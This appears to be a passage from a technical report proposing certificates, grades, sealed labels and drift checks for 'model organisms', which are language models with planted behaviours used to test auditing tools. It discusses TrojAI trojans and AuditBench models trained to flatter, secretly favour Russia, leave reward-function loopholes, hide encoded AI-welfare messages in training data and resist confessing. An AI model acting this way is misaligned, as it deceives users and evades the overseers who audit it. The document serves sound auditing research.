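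Producers of physical reference materials already record changes to their certificates. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, publishes a log of them, which includes withdrawing a value for the drug salbutamol and adding missing units to certified values. When NIST revises a certificate, it keeps the original number, includes a revision history and, where appropriate, sends the new version to owners of the material. The issuer of a downloadable dataset may not know who has a copy, so it should at least offer a mailing list for revisions.

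Hansen and colleagues' genome went through four versions between November 2022 and July 2024, with 38,037 small corrections. They sorted many of the proposed corrections into batches, and volunteers used a public list of issues to check a random selection from each. If more than half of the checked corrections were right, the researchers applied the whole batch. This rule is reasonable for a genome of six billion letters, but it would be a poor one for 2,000 transcripts, where people can check every correction. If only 60 of 100 proposed reversals of yes-or-no labels were right, applying the whole batch would fix 60 labels and spoil 40.

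A change log for the invented transcripts might look like this:

| Item | Change in version 1.1 | Reason | Source of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0412** | "False report" changed to "accurate report" | The agent ran the tests under a different file name. | Random audit |
| **0977** | Removed | Near-copy of item 0976. | Issuer's duplicate search |
| **1530** | "Accurate report" changed to "false report" | The log shows that the agent's upload failed. | Developer whose tool disagreed with the label |

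The last column matters because developers mostly report labels that count against their own tools. If one developer reports far more errors than the others, that developer's score will rise even if all the corrections are right. Wrong labels that the tool happened to match will stay in the dataset. A new random audit would show how many errors remain in version 1.1.

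## Writing, grading and issuing the certificate

Once the measurements are finished, the issuer must combine the property statement, the manifest, the rate with its uncertainty and the panel of side effects into one document that someone outside the project can use. ISO 33401:2024, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists what the paperwork for a reference material must contain. The standard is about physical materials, but nearly every item on its list has a counterpart for an AI model.

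### What ISO 33401 requires

Under the standard, a *reference material certificate* accompanies a certified material, and a *product information sheet* accompanies any other reference material. Both need the same basic information, such as the intended use and the storage conditions. A certificate also needs a description of the material, the value with its uncertainty, a statement of traceability, and the name and function of the officer who approved it. Some other items are optional.

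| Item in ISO 33401 | Where it belongs | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Title and version** | Both documents | Type of document, version number and list of changes |
| **Identifier and name** | Both documents | Register number, hash of the manifest, and a name that doesn't give away the trigger |
| **Producer's name and contact details** | Both documents | Issuer, with an address for reporting errors |
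| **Intended use** | Both documents | Types of tool that the fixture can test |
| **Minimum sample size** | Both documents | Smallest number of prompts and responses that a tester should collect |
| **Period of validity** | Both documents | Expiry date, and any event that ends validity sooner |
| **Commutability** | Both documents | Side-effect panel, and any comparison with natural cases |
| **Storage** | Both documents | Location of the files, commit hashes, and who keeps the backup |
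| **Handling and use** | Both documents | Serving setup, including system prompt and chat template |
| **Components of the document** | Both documents | List of attachments, with their hashes |
| **Property of interest** | Both documents | The behaviour in words, and the rates that describe it |
| **Procedure, for an operationally defined property** | Both documents | Prompts, judge, judge's instructions and scoring rule |
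| **Description of the material** | Certificate only | Base model, training data and training method |
| **Value and uncertainty** | Certificate only | Trigger rate and off-trigger rate, with intervals |
| **Traceability** | Certificate only | Chain from the judge's verdicts through human labels to the scoring rule |
| **Approving officer** | Certificate only | Name and function of the person who takes responsibility for the values |
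| **Safety information** | Optional | Harmful output to expect, and whether the model may have tools or internet access |
| **Subcontractors** | Optional | Second laboratory, labelling firm and hosting company |
| **Indicative values** | Optional | Rates without a full uncertainty |
| **Legal notice** | Optional | Licences for the base model and the data |
| **Certification report** | Optional | Longer document with the raw counts, labels and calculations |

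The certificate needs a minimum sample size because a handful of prompts can be unrepresentative, just as a tiny pinch of powder may not have the same composition as the rest of the jar. Given the spread between prompts in the earlier worked example, a tester who used only ten would have an uncertainty of about ± 20 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone.

The container also needs its own short text. The standard's final draft requires this text to identify the material uniquely and direct the user to the right document. A model's repository page serves as its container, so the page should display the register number prominently. The page doesn't need to describe the behaviour, and shouldn't do so if the model is meant for a blind test.

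ISO's definition of an operationally defined property requires a procedure that is "documented and widely accepted", and no procedure for measuring a planted behaviour appears to meet that requirement yet. The issuer of a model's certificate can therefore follow the standard's list of contents, but shouldn't claim that the certificate conforms to the standard.

### Three grades of fixture

Few research teams will want to do all this work for every model they train, and for many purposes they don't need to. Grades let an issuer state how much evidence supports each label.

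NIST's system is a useful starting point. Beauchamp and colleagues list six conditions for a certified value: a defined property, homogeneity, stability, accuracy, traceability and adequate documentation. If any of the first three is in doubt, NIST gives no value. If only the others fall short, it gives a non-certified value.

The grades below apply the same reasoning to models. They are a proposal that no organisation has adopted. They need their own names because "Standard Reference Material" is NIST's registered trademark.

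| Grade | NIST's counterpart | Evidence needed | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified** | Standard Reference Material | Everything for the "measured" grade, plus a correction for the judge's errors, a full uncertainty, a documented chain to the scoring rule, and agreement with a second laboratory | Comparing tools, and deciding which to buy or rely on |
| **Measured** | Reference Material | Property statement, manifest, and trigger and off-trigger rates from several serving setups on at least two dates, with the base model's rates alongside | Developing a tool, and routine checks |
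| **Research** | Research Grade Test Material | Manifest, and an account of the behaviour that the makers tried to plant and how they did it | Early research, and comparisons between laboratories |

The certified grade should be rare, and a research grade does not mean that a model has failed. NIST uses its research-grade materials partly to find out whether anyone needs a proper reference material, and an issuer could do the same before paying for hundreds of human labels.

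A single model can also have values of different grades. NIST's certificates may include non-certified values, in a separate section so that nobody confuses them with certified ones. Beauchamp and colleagues note that a non-certified value needs a fuller explanation than a certified one. Because NIST isn't claiming that it is the true value, users have to know how NIST measured it and what the uncertainty represents. An issuer might certify a model's trigger rate but report its confession rate as non-certified because only one laboratory measured it.

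The grade reflects the evidence for the label, not the model's quality as a test. A model with a trigger rate measured at 30% ± 4% could earn the highest grade, while a much more challenging model that nobody has measured properly would stay at the lowest.

NIST's timetable would be too slow for AI. It allows one or two years to develop and evaluate a material, then up to three years for the measurements and documentation. By then, few people would still be interested in the base model. But an issuer of AI certificates has no material to process or bottle. The slowest step is probably the human labelling, so a few weeks should usually be enough.

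### Who issues, who measures and who approves

ISO defines a producer as any public or private body fully responsible for planning the work, deciding on the values and their uncertainties, authorising them and issuing the document. The producer can pay others to do the measurements but remains responsible for the result. A university group, an AI company or a national institute could do this for models. A company that sells auditing tools would be a poor choice, because it would gain from certifying fixtures on which its own tool does well.

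A single institute wouldn't have to measure every fixture. For some gas mixtures, NIST certifies materials together with commercial producers, who follow its protocols and link their values to its standards. These producers can then use the mark "NIST Traceable Reference Material". An institute could likewise publish a procedure for a few common behaviours and let approved laboratories issue certificates under it.

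The people who trained a model shouldn't measure it, because they know which prompts work best and hope for a high trigger rate. In a small team, the measurer could be a colleague who receives only the files and the property statement. The trainers can also hand over the model organism and its control under code names, so that the measurer learns which is which only after recording both rates.

For the certified grade, a second laboratory then repeats the measurement. It should work only from the draft certificate, and any question it has to ask the first laboratory points to a gap in that document. The second laboratory may also catch mistakes that the first can't find by repeating its own runs, such as using the wrong chat template in all of them.

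Two laboratories that use the same prompts should agree more closely than an uncertainty of ± 8% implies, because most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. If they disagree, the issuer should find the cause rather than just average the results. If it can't find the cause, it should issue the model at a lower grade or not at all.

Finally, an officer who neither built nor measured the model compares the draft with the records. The officer should confirm that the measurement plan predates the results, that the hashes match the files both laboratories used, and that the second laboratory's report is complete. The officer then approves the certificate, and the issuer signs it together with the manifest.

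### Digital certificates and a public register

Most certificates for reference materials are on paper or in PDF files, and technicians type the values into their instruments' software by hand. Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM) is developing a replacement that software can read directly. *The Digital Reference Material Document* (Prellwitz, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a structured file with separate parts for administrative data, the material, its measured properties, statements about use and storage, and signatures. The producer can add comments and attach other files. The format covers everything ISO 33401 requires of a certificate.

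A machine-readable certificate would be even more useful for a model, because the tester's equipment is already software. The program that runs the test could read the certificate, load the correct chat template, and stop if the certificate has expired or the sampling temperature is wrong. BAM designed its format for physical materials, so an issuer would have to attach the prompts, the judge's instructions and the serving setup as files, or extend the format to include them.

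The format was still at version 0.2.0 in September 2025, and its developers listed verifying the issuer's identity as a remaining challenge. Germany's national accreditation body already offers a partial solution, an electronic seal for the organisations it accredits. Anyone who receives a sealed file can check that the organisation's accreditation is valid.

A signature remains valid even after the issuer has lost confidence in the value, so testers also need a place to look up a certificate's current status. BAM hosts COMAR, an international database in which producers have listed more than 2,000 reference materials, and has uploaded several of the new digital documents there. A register of fixtures could be much simpler. Each entry would need the fixture's number, issuer and grade, the current certificate's hash and dates, and a status of valid, suspended, withdrawn, expired or replaced.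 The register should keep entries for withdrawn fixtures, because people will still read papers that used them.

### Sealed labels for blind tests

A complete certificate reveals the answer to a blind test, as does a provenance record. Even the word "control" ruins a test of false alarms. The easiest solution is to give the certificate only to the person who organises the test. But if the issuer also organises the test, or has an interest in the result, the auditors have to trust that nobody changed the label after seeing their answers.

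The issuer can remove the need for this trust with a *sealed label*, which cryptographers call a commitment. It works as follows:

1. The issuer writes the label in a file, including the fixture's number, the hash of its manifest, the behaviour and the certified values.
2. A computer generates a long random string, *r*, for this fixture alone.
3. The issuer joins the string to the label, *L*, and publishes the hash of the result in the register: *c* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *L*).
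4. The auditors examine the model and submit their findings.
5. The issuer publishes *r* and *L*. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it equals *c*.

Hashing alone would hide a long provenance record but not a short label. If each model in a test has one of AuditBench's 14 behaviours or none, an auditor could hash all 15 possible labels and find the match in less than a second. Adding a random 256-bit string to the label before hashing makes this impossible in practice, because the auditor would have to guess the string as well. Each fixture needs its own string. If the issuer reused one, revealing it with the first label would let auditors work out all the other labels in the same way.

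The issuer can't swap the label later, because a different one wouldn't match the published hash. But an issuer could still cheat more simply by publishing two sealed labels for the same model, one positive and one negative, and opening whichever suits the result. The register should therefore accept only one sealed label per manifest. It should also record the date on which the issuer has promised to open it, so that an awkward label can't stay sealed forever.

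Everything that remains public must look the same for model organisms and controls. A telling file name or an unusual system prompt would reveal which is which. The issuer can't use a model that is already public, because an auditor could look up its file hashes. Opening the label makes the model useless for blind tests, so an issuer needs a steady supply of new fixtures. The seal doesn't stop somebody from leaking the answer or show that the label was correct.

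Prellwitz and colleagues mention a more flexible technique that lets the holder of a digital certificate prove selected facts from it without revealing the rest. An issuer could use this to prove that a fixture has an unexpired certificate of the highest grade while hiding the fixture's behaviour. For most tests, a hash is simpler and good enough.

### Restricted release for harmful fixtures

Some fixtures are too dangerous to publish. A model that secretly inserts security holes into certain customers' code could help criminals, and its full certificate would show them the trigger and how to make more such models.

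In such a case, the issuer can split the certificate into two parts. The public part gives the fixture's number, issuer, grade, status and general type of behaviour, and explains how to apply for access. The restricted part contains the trigger, the prompts and the training data, and goes only to approved testers. If the public part includes a hash of the restricted part, these testers can confirm they received the right document.

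The model can stay on the issuer's computers, and testers can send their tools to it, as with secret datasets. Outsiders then can't check the label, so the second laboratory should have access to everything. If a fixture's only planted behaviour is flattery, the risk is small, and secrecy after the test would do more harm than good.

### What TrojAI released and what it held back

The nearest precedent for this is TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in 2019. It aimed to detect *trojans*, hidden behaviours that attackers plant in AI models and activate with a trigger. NIST helped produce the models and ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 models in the programme's datasets, about half of them with trojans. The models range from tiny classifiers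 of malicious files to language models with nine billion parameters.

NIST kept the test models to itself instead of sealing its labels. Research teams could download a labelled training set, then submit their detection programs to NIST, which ran each one on unseen models in a virtual machine with no network connection. NIST decided against releasing the test models because researchers could then have solved the problem by hand. Research code often needs its authors' help to run, so NIST had to provide a separate server for debugging. This arrangement wouldn't work for an auditing agent that has to reach a commercial model over the internet, so sealed labels are better suited to such tools.

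In NIST's *image classification dec2020*, each model's label was a single integer in a file called "ground_truth.csv", indicating whether the model had a trojan. Other files in NIST's *image classification aug2020* included the settings used to generate the data and the model, the model's accuracy on example images and, for some models, an image of the trigger. These files gave users a good account of the model's origin, but the label had no stated uncertainty or expiry date.

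NIST did have conditions for release. It set aside another 28,235 models. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* explains that some were extras and others fell short on accuracy or on the trojan's success rate. The success rate is the same idea as a trigger rate, and accuracy on ordinary inputs serves much the same purpose as a low off-trigger rate. Reese and colleagues explain that a badly trained model that keeps mistaking one road sign for another is hard to tell from a model with a trojan. Detection programs raised many false alarms for this reason, even though the testers tried to make their models as accurate as possible.

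A model could have an effective trojan and still make a poor test. In an early round with language models, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model had seen the phrase so often in training that it would supply the other two words when given only "mercury", which made the trojans very easy to detect. For a later round, the team trained models to answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product. The models invented advertisements that were not in their training data.

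NIST's *llm pretrain apr2024* describes a language-model round in which half of the models had trojans. Half of all the models were fully fine-tuned, and the rest used an adapter. This mix was a sensible precaution. If each training method was as common among trojaned models as among clean ones, a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the method. But the round had only 12 test models, about six of them trojaned, so a single wrong label would change a tool's measured hit rate by about 17 percentage points.

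NIST warned users of the first round that four models labelled as poisoned contained no trigger, because the program that embedded triggers had a bug. Two were in the training set and two in the test set. The test set had 100 models, so if half were labelled positive, a perfect detector would have matched at most 48 of the 50 positive labels, or 96%. NIST also added the warning to the dataset's public record, with the four models' identification numbers and an instruction not to use them.

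In these four cases, the label evidently recorded what the program was supposed to do rather than what the model did. Measuring each finished model's response to its trigger, without relying on the builders' records, should have caught all four errors.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for the invented model that praises Anthropic employees' writing. All its details are fictional. Its trigger rate comes from the earlier worked example, so it uses that example's 100 trigger prompts instead of the 400 in the first property statement.

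| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Document** | Certificate for a model organism, version 1.0, with annexes A to E |
| **Identifier** | MO-0127. Annex A lists the hash of every file. |
| **Issuer** | Example Measurement Institute. Please report errors to the address in the register. |
| **Grade** | Certified. See the register for the current status. |
| **Description** | Adapter for an open 70-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on example conversations. Annex A contains the full provenance record. |
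| **Behaviour in words** | When users say that they work at Anthropic and ask for feedback on their own writing, the model praises the writing and mentions none of its faults. |
| **Certified trigger rate** | 75% ± 8% (multiplier 2, level of confidence about 95%), for all requests of the kind in annex B |
| **Certified off-trigger rate** | 1.3% (95% interval 0.7% to 2.2%), for the same kind of request from users with other employers |
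| **Base model** | About 2% on the same trigger prompts, and possibly zero |
| **Non-certified value** | Confession rate 2%, from one laboratory, without correction for the judge's errors |
| **Procedure** | 100 trigger prompts with ten responses each, and 1,000 off-trigger prompts with one response each, spread evenly over the five setups. Annex B contains the prompts, the judge's version and instructions, and the scoring rule. |
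| **Judge's errors** | Sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.97, from 400 responses labelled by people. People also read every off-trigger response that the judge flagged. |
| **Traceability** | To version 1.2 of the issuer's own scoring rule, through human labels made in April 2026. No widely accepted procedure exists for this behaviour. |
| **Serving setup** | Any of the five combinations of processor and software in annex C, with the attached system prompt and chat template, reasoning off, temperature 1.0 and 16-bit precision |
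| **Minimum sample** | 100 trigger prompts with ten responses each |
| **Intended use** | Testing auditing tools that write the user's messages and read the replies |
| **Not suitable for** | Ranking such tools against tools that read internal activity, or blind tests after 31 August 2026 |
| **Commutability** | Not established. Annex D contains the side-effect panel. |
| **Storage and access** | Public repository at the commit hash in annex A, with a backup at the institute. The model needs no special precautions. |
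| **Second laboratory** | 73% on the same 100 trigger prompts, in May 2026. Annex E contains its report. |
| **Validity** | 1 June to 30 November 2026. The register held only a sealed label until 31 August. |
| **Approval** | A. Example, head of certification, who took no part in building or measuring the model. The institute's digital signature covers this certificate and all annexes. |

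## Checking a fixture against its certificate before use

The specimen certificate puts the trigger rate of its model organism, MO-0127, at 75% ± 8%. The issuer measured that rate on its own copy and its own computers. A tester who downloads the model has to find out whether the new copy behaves the same way, and can do so in this order:

1. Verify the signature on the certificate and recalculate the file hashes.
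2. Look up the certificate's current status in the register.
3. Load the model in one of the certified serving setups.
4. Run it on a modest number of trigger and off-trigger prompts.
5. Run the base model on the same prompts.
6. Compare the results with the certificate, then accept the fixture, reject it or look for the fault.

The quickest checks come first, so that nobody spends a day measuring the wrong file. The tester should also finish all six checks before trying an auditing tool on the fixture. A team that checks only the fixtures its tool failed on will throw out some of the tool's misses and none of its hits, which unfairly raises the tool's score.

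### Before any measurement

If a hash doesn't match, or the register lists the certificate as suspended, withdrawn or expired, the tester can stop there. Otherwise, the tester next compares the fixture's grade and intended use with the planned test. NIST makes a similar distinction for its own materials. According to Beauchamp and colleagues, results linked to its lower-grade materials can show whether two methods agree or whether one method gives consistent results, but validating a method requires a higher-grade material.

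Matching hashes show that the right files are on the disk, but not that the software is using them. A serving program may apply its own chat template instead of the attached one, or load the base model and ignore the adapter. To catch a wrong template, the issuer can attach one short conversation exactly as the model should receive it, including the markers. The tester then prints what the software sends to the model and compares the two texts. The run on the base model should catch an ignored adapter.

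### How far a measured rate may be from the certified one

The tester's rate will almost never be exactly 75%. A common rule in metrology accepts a measured value *m* as agreeing with a certified value *c* if

|*m* − *c*| ≤ 2 × √(*u*(certificate)² + *u*(user)²)

The two *u*'s are standard uncertainties. If the two errors are independent, the square root is the standard uncertainty of the difference between the values. For a sound fixture, the difference should fall within twice that uncertainty about 95% of the time.

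Certificates usually state the expanded uncertainty, which the tester has to convert to a standard uncertainty. Linsinger (2010) explains in a guide for users of European reference materials that the tester normally divides it by the multiplier on the certificate. For MO-0127, 8% divided by 2 gives 0.04. On some certificates, the number after the ± is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for the average of several laboratories' results. The divisor is then a factor from Student's *t* distribution, which depends on the number of laboratories. For six laboratories it is 2.57, so ± 8% would mean a standard uncertainty of 0.031.

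Suppose the certified rate is 75% with a standard uncertainty of 0.04, and the tester's own standard uncertainty is 0.05. The limit is 2 × √(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.128, or 12.8 percentage points. A measured rate of 65% passes because it is 10 points from the certified value. Rates of 60% and 90% both fail because each is 15 points away, and the limit applies in both directions.

If the tester's uncertainty is 0.10, the limit grows to about 21.5 points, and any rate from about 54% to 96% passes. The rule therefore allows larger deviations when the test is less precise. With the spread between prompts in the earlier worked example, 50 new prompts with ten responses each give an uncertainty of about 0.05, and ten prompts give about 0.10. If a fault reduced the true rate from 75% to 60%, the check with 50 prompts would detect it about two times in three, and the check with ten prompts about one time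 in four.

A pass means either that the fixture matches its certificate on the points checked or that the check was too weak to find a disagreement. The tester should decide beforehand how large a fault would matter, calculate the check's detection limit, and add prompts until the check could reasonably detect a fault of that size.

### Reusing the certified prompts

The calculation above assumes that the tester writes new prompts of the certified kind. Sending the 100 attached prompts instead makes the check much sharper, because some of the uncertainties then affect both measurements equally and cancel:

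- **The choice of prompts** cancels completely. If the 100 prompts happen to be unusually provocative, they are so for both parties.
- **The judge's error rates** cancel if the tester uses the same version of the judge with the same instructions and applies the issuer's correction.
- **The randomness of the responses** doesn't cancel, because each party samples its own. In the earlier example it contributes about 0.012 to each measurement.
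- **Differences between serving setups** don't cancel either. They contribute 0.020, which the tester should count only once.

The limit is now 2 × √(0.012² + 0.012² + 0.020²), or about 5 points, so any rate below about 70% fails. The tester has to collect 1,000 responses, but nobody has to label them.

The check cannot detect errors that affect the issuer's and tester's measurements equally. For example, if the issuer's judge mistakes ordinary politeness for flattery, the tester's identical judge will do the same, and the two rates will still agree. Reusing the issuer's prompts shows that the tester's copy behaves like the one the issuer measured. Testing whether the certified value is reliable requires new prompts, and preferably a second judge with its own human labels. A tester whose tool writes its own prompts should use some of those and some of the issuer's.

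### What the base model's result adds

The certificate also gives the base model's rate, about 2% in the example. Running both models helps the tester to locate a fault:

| Fixture's trigger rate | Base model's rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the certificate** | Agrees | The fixture is ready for use, provided that the off-trigger rate agrees too. |
| **About the same as the base model's** | Agrees | The software hasn't loaded the adapter, or the system prompt or chat template is wrong. |
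| **Agrees** | Much too high | The tester has the wrong base model, or a judge that flags too much. The fixture's agreement may be luck. |
| **Too high** | Too high | The judge is probably too strict, or the new prompts invite the behaviour from any model. |

With three comparisons (trigger rate, off-trigger rate and base model), a good fixture has roughly a 14% chance of failing at least one if the errors are independent. The tester can reasonably repeat a failed comparison once with more prompts. Repeating it until it passes would make the check worthless, so the tester should write down the number of attempts in advance.

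A control model needs a different rule, because its certificate gives an upper bound. Suppose the bound is 0.11%. The tester sends 300 new trigger prompts once each. The judge will flag some responses by mistake, perhaps nine, so the tester reads every flagged response to count the real cases. If the true rate were 0.11%, two or more real cases would turn up only about 4% of the time, so the tester can accept the control if there is at most one. A control that misbehaves in 1% of its responses would fail this check about 80% of the time, but one that misbehaves in 0.2% would usually pass.

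### Thirteen AuditBench models re-tested

Kane and colleagues appear to have published the fullest check of whether public model organisms show their labelled behaviours. They wanted clear-cut fixtures for trying limited-parameter finetuning, so they first screened 13 models from AuditBench. They *preregistered* the criteria, meaning they recorded them before seeing the results.

All 13 models were versions of Qwen3-14B that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession. The screening omitted one of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, in which a model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. The researchers don't explain the omission, but their example prompts are all single messages, which could hardly reveal a change over a conversation.

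A model had to meet two criteria:

- Its rate of positive responses to trigger prompts had to exceed 50%.
- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate minus that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points.

The second criterion can reject a model that easily meets the first. Suppose each model gives 50 independent responses, and the model organism shows the behaviour in 55% of its responses and the base model in 25%. The gap is 30 percentage points, but its interval runs from about 12 to 48 points, so the model organism fails. If the base model's rate were 10%, the interval would start at about 29 points and the same model organism would pass.

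The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the two models' responses separately. If both models answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would usually have given a narrower interval. The criterion may therefore have been slightly stricter than it looks.

Seven models passed and six failed. The planted behaviours of the seven that passed are opposing AI regulation, protecting animals, praising Anthropic researchers, inventing references, encouraging emotional attachment, defending the dignity of objects and hard-coding answers to programming tests. The researchers' results table shows only whether each model passed; the rates are in charts. A model that failed may still show some of its planted behaviour.

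The table below compares the labels of the six with what the check looked for. The last column is an interpretation, and the researchers offer no explanation of their own.

| Failed model | Behaviour on AuditBench's label | What counted in the re-test | Possible reason for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flattery** | Always flatters the user in a sensible way | Undeserved praise for weak work, without honest criticism | A model that compliments the user and then names the flaws fits the label but scores 0. |
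| **Secret loyalty** | Subtly prefers Russia's interests in policy discussions | A conclusion that favours Russian state positions | A slanted answer with a neutral conclusion scores 0. |
| **Self-promotion** | Subtly promotes itself, for example in summaries | Promoting PRISM-4 or its developer, or softening criticism of them | The model may not identify with PRISM-4 unless the system prompt tells it to. |
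| **Defer to users** | Agrees with users who are wrong | Affirming a false claim or failing to correct it | The model may give way only when the user insists. |
| **Reward wireheading** | Leaves loopholes when it writes reward functions, the rules that score an AI during training | A scoring rule that an AI could exploit, with no warning about it | The base model may write such rules too, which would narrow the gap. |
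| **AI-welfare data poisoning** | Hides encoded messages about AI welfare in what it takes to be synthetic training data | No judge's instructions given, so perhaps a program searched for the codes | The prompts may not have convinced the model that it was producing training data. |

### Why the six may have failed

The simplest explanation is that the behaviours are weak in these models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Qwen models show the planted behaviours, but not necessarily at rates above 50%. They deliberately made at least two of the six behaviours subtle (secret loyalty and self-promotion).

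But the conditions of the two measurements also differed. AuditBench's strength test used two-turn conversations and the PRISM-4 system prompt, while Kane and colleagues' examples are single messages. In the re-test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each response from 0 to 100 against a short description of the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues' description of the re-test omits the system prompt, the chat template, the number of prompts and the score at which a response counted as positive. Their judge's instructions for self-promotion mention PRISM-4, but this doesn't show that the tested model had been told it was PRISM-4. Most of these details should be in the code and data that accompany their paper.

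A missing system prompt or a wrong template can't fully explain the failures, because seven models passed, presumably under the same conditions. Either could still have weakened some behaviours more than others. Self-promotion was probably the most affected, since a model that identifies itself as Qwen is unlikely to promote itself as PRISM-4.

For flattery, the most likely explanation seems to be a difference in definition, since the label describes a model that is always pleasant and the re-test checked for one that is dishonest about bad work. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated auditor reliably found both flattery and self-promotion in ordinary conversation with the Llama versions. The Qwen models may be weaker, but it would be rash to call the flattery label wrong based on a narrower test.

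The deference result is harder to explain by a difference in definition, because the label and the re-test cover nearly the same behaviour. The number of conversation turns may matter. On the Llama versions, the automated auditor identified deference in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 with access to reports from Petri, a tool that holds conversations of up to 15 turns. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that single messages reveal this kind of behaviour only inconsistently.

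A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. It would run the six models under AuditBench's own conditions, then replace the prompts, the judge with its instructions, the system prompt and the template one at a time. If the rates are already low under AuditBench's conditions, the behaviours are weak. If the rates fall sharply after one replacement, a certificate should name that condition prominently.

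A weak behaviour matters more in models of this type than in most. Averaged over its different tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the Llama models trained in the same way, compared with 51.3% on the easiest type. A score that low could mean that a model hides its behaviour well or that it barely has the behaviour, and only a trigger rate can distinguish the two.

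Users should include off-trigger prompts in their check, because neither the re-test's criterion nor that of AuditBench's strength test covers them. The researchers did write such prompts, and the one for the model that praises Anthropic researchers is excellent. It repeats a request for feedback on a safety test word for word, with OpenAI in place of Anthropic. The one for invented references is less useful because it asks for a well-known paper in a different field, while the trigger prompt asks for a paper that doesn't seem to exist. A model might invent a reference in response to the trigger prompt merely because there was no real one to give.

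### Do users who can rerun the test need a certificate?

Kane and colleagues learned what they needed without a certificate. This could mean that anyone able to carry out the checks in this section can measure the fixture themselves and ignore the issuer.

For a single study, that is often true, because a measurement made under the experiment's own conditions is more relevant than somebody else's made under different ones. These researchers needed to know only which models behaved clearly enough for their purpose. They were also right to settle the criteria first.

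But AuditBench gives no certified value with an uncertainty, so they had to invent those criteria, and the decision rule can't be applied to their results. When six models failed, nobody could tell whether the fixtures had faults or the test measured something else. With a certificate, they could have run the attached prompts and known what result to expect to within a few points.

The certificate also saves work. The issuer in the example ran the full measurement ten times and had people label 400 responses. The tester needs one run of 1,000 responses and no human labelling. This saving grows with the number of users, and AuditBench has several. Anthropic, for example, reports state-of-the-art results on it for an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own planted behaviour. The adapter learns from other models paired with their known behaviours, so these behaviour labels matter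 in training as well as in testing.

A rerun can't check some of what a certificate contains, such as the provenance record. Few users will want to repeat the thousands of prompts used to establish a control's upper bound. In a blind test, the auditors mustn't measure the trigger rate, because they would need to know the trigger to do so.

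## Detecting drift, and renewing or withdrawing a certificate

The certificate for MO-0127 expires after six months, even if the model's parameters have not changed. As long as the hash matches, the parameters are exactly the ones the issuer measured, however old the file is.

But the certified rate also depends on the prompts, the serving setup and the judge, and any of these can change while the parameters stay the same. *Drift* is a change that makes a fixture, as someone runs and measures it, stop matching its label. The table lists the usual causes.

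| What changes | Symptom | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| **Files replaced under the same name** | A new download behaves differently from an older copy. | Compare the hashes with the manifest. |
| **Chat template** | The trigger rate drops, or the model continues the user's text instead of answering it. | Print the text that the software sends to the model and compare it with the issuer's example. |
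| **Inference library (the software that runs the model)** | The rate shifts after an upgrade, often for the base model too. | Run the old and new versions side by side on the same prompts. |
| **Quantization** | The rate rises or falls although the answers remain fluent. | Compare the hashes or, for a hosted copy, the token probabilities. |
| **Hardware** | Individual answers differ, and the rate may shift. | Repeat the behavioural run on the new processor. |
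| **Judge retired or updated** | The rates of all fixtures scored by that judge move together. | Have the current judge rescore stored responses. |
| **Edited prompts** | The rate changes, but only on the new prompts. | Compare the hash of the prompt file, then rerun the original prompts. |
| **Auditing tools trained on the published behaviour** | A tool's hit rate rises on this fixture but not on new ones. | Test the tool on fixtures whose labels are still sealed. |

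The last cause doesn't affect the fixture. MO-0127 would still praise Anthropic employees' writing in 75% of its responses, and every measurement would match the certificate. But if a developer has tuned a tool on that behaviour, a hit on MO-0127 may show only that the tool recognises this one fixture. The issuer should then change the intended use from testing tools to developing them.

### How much the serving setup matters

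Even an unchanged setup may not give the same answer twice. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same request, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

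The main cause is that servers process requests in batches. Batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and so the rounding. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, a program for running language models.

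These small differences probably average out in a trigger rate, since there is no obvious reason why they would favour the planted behaviour. But because of them, a tester can't detect drift by checking whether the model repeats an answer word for word, unless the software removes the effect of batch size. Even then, the answer may change with a different processor or software version.

A faulty chat template does much more damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, another program for running models. The test sent 4,000 requests and counted the model's valid *tool calls*, which are requests to run an outside program such as a search engine. The model made 1,286 valid calls on Moonshot's own service but 218 on vLLM, mainly because vLLM silently dropped a setting that the template needed. As a result,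 the text ended after the user's message, without the marker that opens the model's turn. Moonshot corrected the template files in the same repository, and the count rose to 1,007 (the post also gives 971). Someone who had recorded only the repository's name and the hash of the weights could not have explained this more than fourfold increase.

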